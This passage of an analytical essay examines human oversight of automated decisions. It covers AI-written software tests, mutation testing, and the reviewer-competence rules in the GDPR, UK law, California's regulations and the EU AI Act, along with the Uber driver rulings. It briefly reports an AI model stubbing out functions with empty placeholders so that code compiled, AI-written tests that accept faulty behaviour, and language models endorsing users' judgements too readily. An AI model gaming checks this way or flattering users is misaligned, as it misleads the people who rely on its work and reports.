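Automated tests evidently now do part of the reviewer's work, and they catch some faults better than a reviewer does. A test suite can repeat a million checks after every change, which no reviewer could do. But somebody has to decide what the right behaviour is before a test can check for it. Bun's tests contained years of such decisions, and the person who judged the tests sufficient had written the original program. Programmers who rely on AI may lose some of their skills or never acquire them, so fewer people may be able to make that judgement.

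An independent check is harder to make when there is no old program for comparison. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who directed an AI agent to write about a million lines of code from scratch in five months. In such a project, the agent often writes the tests too. daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* summarises Microsoft's experience with 878 AI-written pull requests to .NET, its programming platform. Nearly two-thirds of the lines the AI added were tests, and the team found that such tests may treat incorrect behaviour as correct. If a model misinterprets a benefit rule, it could write faulty code and a test that the faulty code passes.

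Engineers can also choose a test that covers too little. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes a project at the bank JP Morgan in which a model translated a coding agent of 648,000 lines into 41,000 lines of another language, and public benchmarks guided improvements. Benchmark scores measure whether the new agent completes the benchmark's tasks, so they can't detect the loss of a function that no task uses. Similarly, while fixing Bun's compilation errors, the model replaced some functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner noticed and told the copies of the model that were reviewing the code to reject such workarounds.

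Managers have their own reasons to accept a weak test. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a program of several million lines in months, and says he knows too many board members who would love to believe it. Bun's rewrite shows that something close to this is possible, but that project had an unusually thorough test suite and an engineer who knew the whole program.

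Suppose the benefits agency's supplier offers an AI-written replacement for the scoring system. The analysts could run last year's claims through both versions and investigate every difference, which would take far less time than reading the code. If all the scores matched, the manager would know that the new version behaved like the old one on those claims, but the new version would still score people with irregular earnings eight points too high. The Bun rewrite also reproduced at least one old programming error. To find such faults, the analysts would have to compare the scores with investigators' findings as well.

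The manager can also ask for evidence of how well the supplier's tests catch faults. The analysts could put 100 known faults, chosen by somebody other than the supplier, into a copy of the software and count how many the tests catch. Programmers call this mutation testing. Catching 60 would suggest a detection rate of roughly 60%, though real faults may be harder to detect than planted ones. The manager should also set the limits at which the agency halts a gradual release, such as a certain rise in withheld payments, and make sure that staff can return to the old version. Staff would need to practise this beforehand, since Knight's attempt to go back to its old code made the losses worse.

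## What the law requires of a human reviewer

An agency can test its software thoroughly and still break the law if the people who review its decisions are unqualified or have no real say. Laws in the European Union, Britain and California all attach consequences to whether a person takes part in an automated decision, but they differ in how much that person has to know.

### From presence to knowledge

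Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person affected can demand that a human intervene. The article does not describe this human. Read literally, it would let an agency escape the rule by having a caseworker click "approve" on whatever the software proposed.

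European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance, quoted by Green, that human involvement has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision. They did not define competence. The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

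The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By similar reasoning, the benefits agency's score might itself count as an automated decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it, even though a caseworker formally decides each claim.

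The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act takes the word "meaningful" from the guidance but does not fully define it, though ministers can add detail by regulation. The Act also allows organisations to automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The UK regulator had warned in 2020, in guidance quoted by Green, that a decision does not escape the rule just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

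California's privacy regulator describes the reviewer more precisely. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, the business must treat the decision as automated, notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

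How demanding this requirement is depends on what "interpret" means. The regulations don't apply to public agencies, but suppose the benefits agency had to meet the same test. A caseworker may know that a score of 78 means a high likelihood of error or fraud. She probably doesn't know that the score runs eight points too high for people with irregular earnings, and that this claimant should therefore have scored 70 and not been flagged. She and almost any other trained employee would pass on a generous reading of "interpret", but only the analysts would pass on a strict one.

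### The AI Act and its postponement

Under the GDPR and the Californian rules, a decision falls into a different legal category if its reviewer is unqualified. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes reviewer competence a separate duty. This duty applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and employers use to choose among applicants.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces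 or other physical features, two people with that competence, training and authority must normally confirm each match separately.

These articles appear to call for both subject and system expertise, but the Act sets no qualification or minimum hit rate. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, required control-room advisors to have a degree or its equivalent. Individual reviewers are also bad at detecting anomalies, as the heart-sound trial showed. A benefits agency would be more likely to comply if it assigned oversight to its analysts as well as its caseworkers.

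Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it can stay exempt as long as its design does not change. However, the original Act gave systems meant for public authorities only until August 2030 to comply.

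The Omnibus also weakened a knowledge requirement that was already in force. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support" the development of that literacy, and need not "guarantee any specific level" in any individual. The stated reason was the burden on organisations, particularly smaller ones.

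The loss may matter little for oversight. The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. This knowledge is general, and a 20-hour course in it did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice. A duty to teach reviewers where their own system fails would probably help oversight more.

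The AI Act, unlike the GDPR, covers only software that "infers" how to produce its outputs. This probably excludes some harmful systems that applied fixed rules written by people, such as Australia's income averaging and the Polish points table.

| Law | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not stated; guidance requires "competence" | Change the decision, according to the guidance | Now |
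| UK Act of 2025 | Not stated | Take a "meaningful" part in the decision | Now |
| California's regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | From 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's capacities and limitations | Disregard, override or stop the system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

None of these laws sets a specific standard of knowledge for the accountable manager, but under Article 26 somebody has to decide whether a reviewer is competent. If that person is a manager who cannot read a validation report, she has to judge expertise she does not have.

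### What Uber could not show

The best-documented test of a reviewer's role is the case of four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud. Uber told the courts that its software had used dozens of rules only to raise the first suspicion, and that a specialised team had then investigated. Internal protocols required the team to consider other facts besides the software's signal. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

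On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of three of the four cases. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced these decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown its work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

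Uber therefore had to show what its reviewers had done, and a protocol with two signatures was not enough. This is a sensible standard, but the case was more about whether reviewers took part than about what they knew. The losing driver's case differed because of an interview, not because the reviewer was better qualified. An interview can reveal a fact the software lacks, but it does not prove that the interviewer knew why the software had flagged the driver or how often such flags were wrong. The law firm BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer should be "authorized and competent", but this is the firm's own comment.

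The penalties since then have not depended on what reviewers knew either. It is easier for a regulator to prove that no one reviewed a decision than that the reviewer was incompetent. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company almost €825 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, says Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings, with no human involved. Uber denies ever having automated permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters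 report carried by Euronext.

In a newer claim, WIE International, a Dutch foundation, argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The software makes these decisions for every trip, which is too many for any team to review individually, however skilled. People could still oversee the overall pattern through system review, but Article 22 is about individual decisions.

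### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The Uber ruling gives drivers a right to a genuine review, which helps them only if a genuine review catches mistakes. Green doubts that such reviews usually do. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be meaningful. He finds that meaningful input in the last group involves three things: the reviewer must be free to disagree with the system, must understand it, and must weigh other information instead of depending on its output.

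He thinks all three fall short. American judges were free to disagree with risk scores, and often did so in ways that kept more people in jail. Explanations meant to help people understand a system can make them trust it more when it is wrong. Automation bias can also persist after training and explicit instructions to check the output. He points out that people can use the right to demand human intervention only after the harm is done, and many don't know they have it.

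Like Bainbridge, Green sees a contradiction in asking staff to correct software that their agency bought because it predicts better than they do. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Judges have a reason to use a score only if it may change some sentences, and in that case the judge's independent view is no longer a complete safeguard.

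He also warns that reviewers take the blame for other people's choices. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the technology companies and later the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The European rules only partly address this problem. Their duties fall mainly on organisations, and the Dutch authority fined Uber itself, but the rules do not prevent an employer from disciplining the last person who handled the file.

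Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses, such as police face recognition, would be ruled out however accurate the software is. The agency would then test people working with the system, first laypeople in a laboratory and then the staff who would use it. An elected body or the public would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology.

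No law described here goes that far. The Amsterdam court made Uber prove that its review was real, but only after the drivers had lost their accounts. Article 27 of the AI Act comes closer. It will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe their human oversight measures, but they don't have to show that the measures catch errors.

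Proof would take more data than an agency might expect. Suppose the benefits agency mixes 50 wrong decisions with 500 correct ones, and its reviewers catch 35 of the errors and overturn five correct decisions. Their hit rate (70 percent) is 70 times their false-alarm rate (1 percent), above the threshold of 49 that applies if 2 percent of real decisions are wrong. But with only five false alarms, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 170, so the test would not show whether it exceeds 49. The agency would need more than 4,000 correct decisions in the test to be reasonably sure that it does. If the manager considers a missed error twice as bad as a wrong reversal, the threshold falls to 24.5, and the smaller test is enough because even the low estimate of 29 exceeds it.

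Green's demand for evidence is the strongest part of his argument, and large agencies could meet it. His claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one is too general. It may be true of a forecast that someone will reoffend, where the reviewer has nothing to look up, but it is not true of a date in a court filing. The law students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes by checking its quotations. The call screeners in Allegheny County also did better than his account implies, as Green acknowledges. The law could reasonably require less evidence for decisions that a reviewer can check against a document than for predictions.

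### Better conditions for the reviewer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of Green's doubts. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects the assumptions that reviewers know what to do, have the power to do it and can make up for a defective system. But it treats these weaknesses in oversight as problems that employers and designers can reduce. The paper does not interpret the law, so an agency that follows its advice cannot assume it has complied with the law.

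The EDPS recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures, giving them enough time, and making sure they can override an output without fear of punishment. Reviewers should also have any specialist knowledge the decision requires, such as how to read an MRI scan. These recommendations are much more specific about "competence, training and authority" than the AI Act is.

Some safeguards have better support than others. The EDPS suggests having a second person check critical decisions, but Uber already required two employees to agree. Training would not have solved the problem in an experiment the EDPS describes, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

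Experts also achieve little without the power to change the system they advise on. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change the algorithm.

The most promising idea comes from airport security, where software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert and measures their hit rate for as long as they do the job, which is close to the evidence Green wants. A benefits agency could do the same with planted claims, as long as it also counted false alarms. The results would be a better basis for regulation than override rates, which some guidance uses to judge whether review is meaningful.

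### Spreading oversight across several people

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, questions the focus on a single reviewer. She argues that professionals develop expertise through dealings with other people, so good oversight depends on how reviewers relate to one another, to the system's developers and to the people affected. She worries that AI will weaken the relationships among reviewers, because someone with a confident answer on the screen has less reason to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did.

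Her article is an opinion piece, and she does not measure whether closer relationships catch more errors. Parts of her argument fit the evidence well, since contact with claimants corrected mistakes in Michigan and an interview decided one driver's case in Amsterdam. If professionals helped developers design and monitor systems, as she suggests, a caseworker could also refer a puzzling case to an analyst, who could check whether it was part of a pattern.

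Knowledge spread across several people may not satisfy the law. California's three conditions all apply to the same reviewer, so an analyst who can interpret the score and a manager who can change the decision may not together count as one qualified human. The AI Act is more flexible, because Article 26 refers to "persons" and requires the organisation to support them. Still, dividing the review could leave nobody clearly responsible, the risk that Gaube and colleagues found in a hiring system.

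The agency could reduce that risk by matching each person's power to what she knows. A caseworker could release a held payment when the file explains the discrepancy. When a sample shows that the scores are wrong, an analyst could switch off the flag for a whole group of claimants until the manager decides whether to suspend the system.
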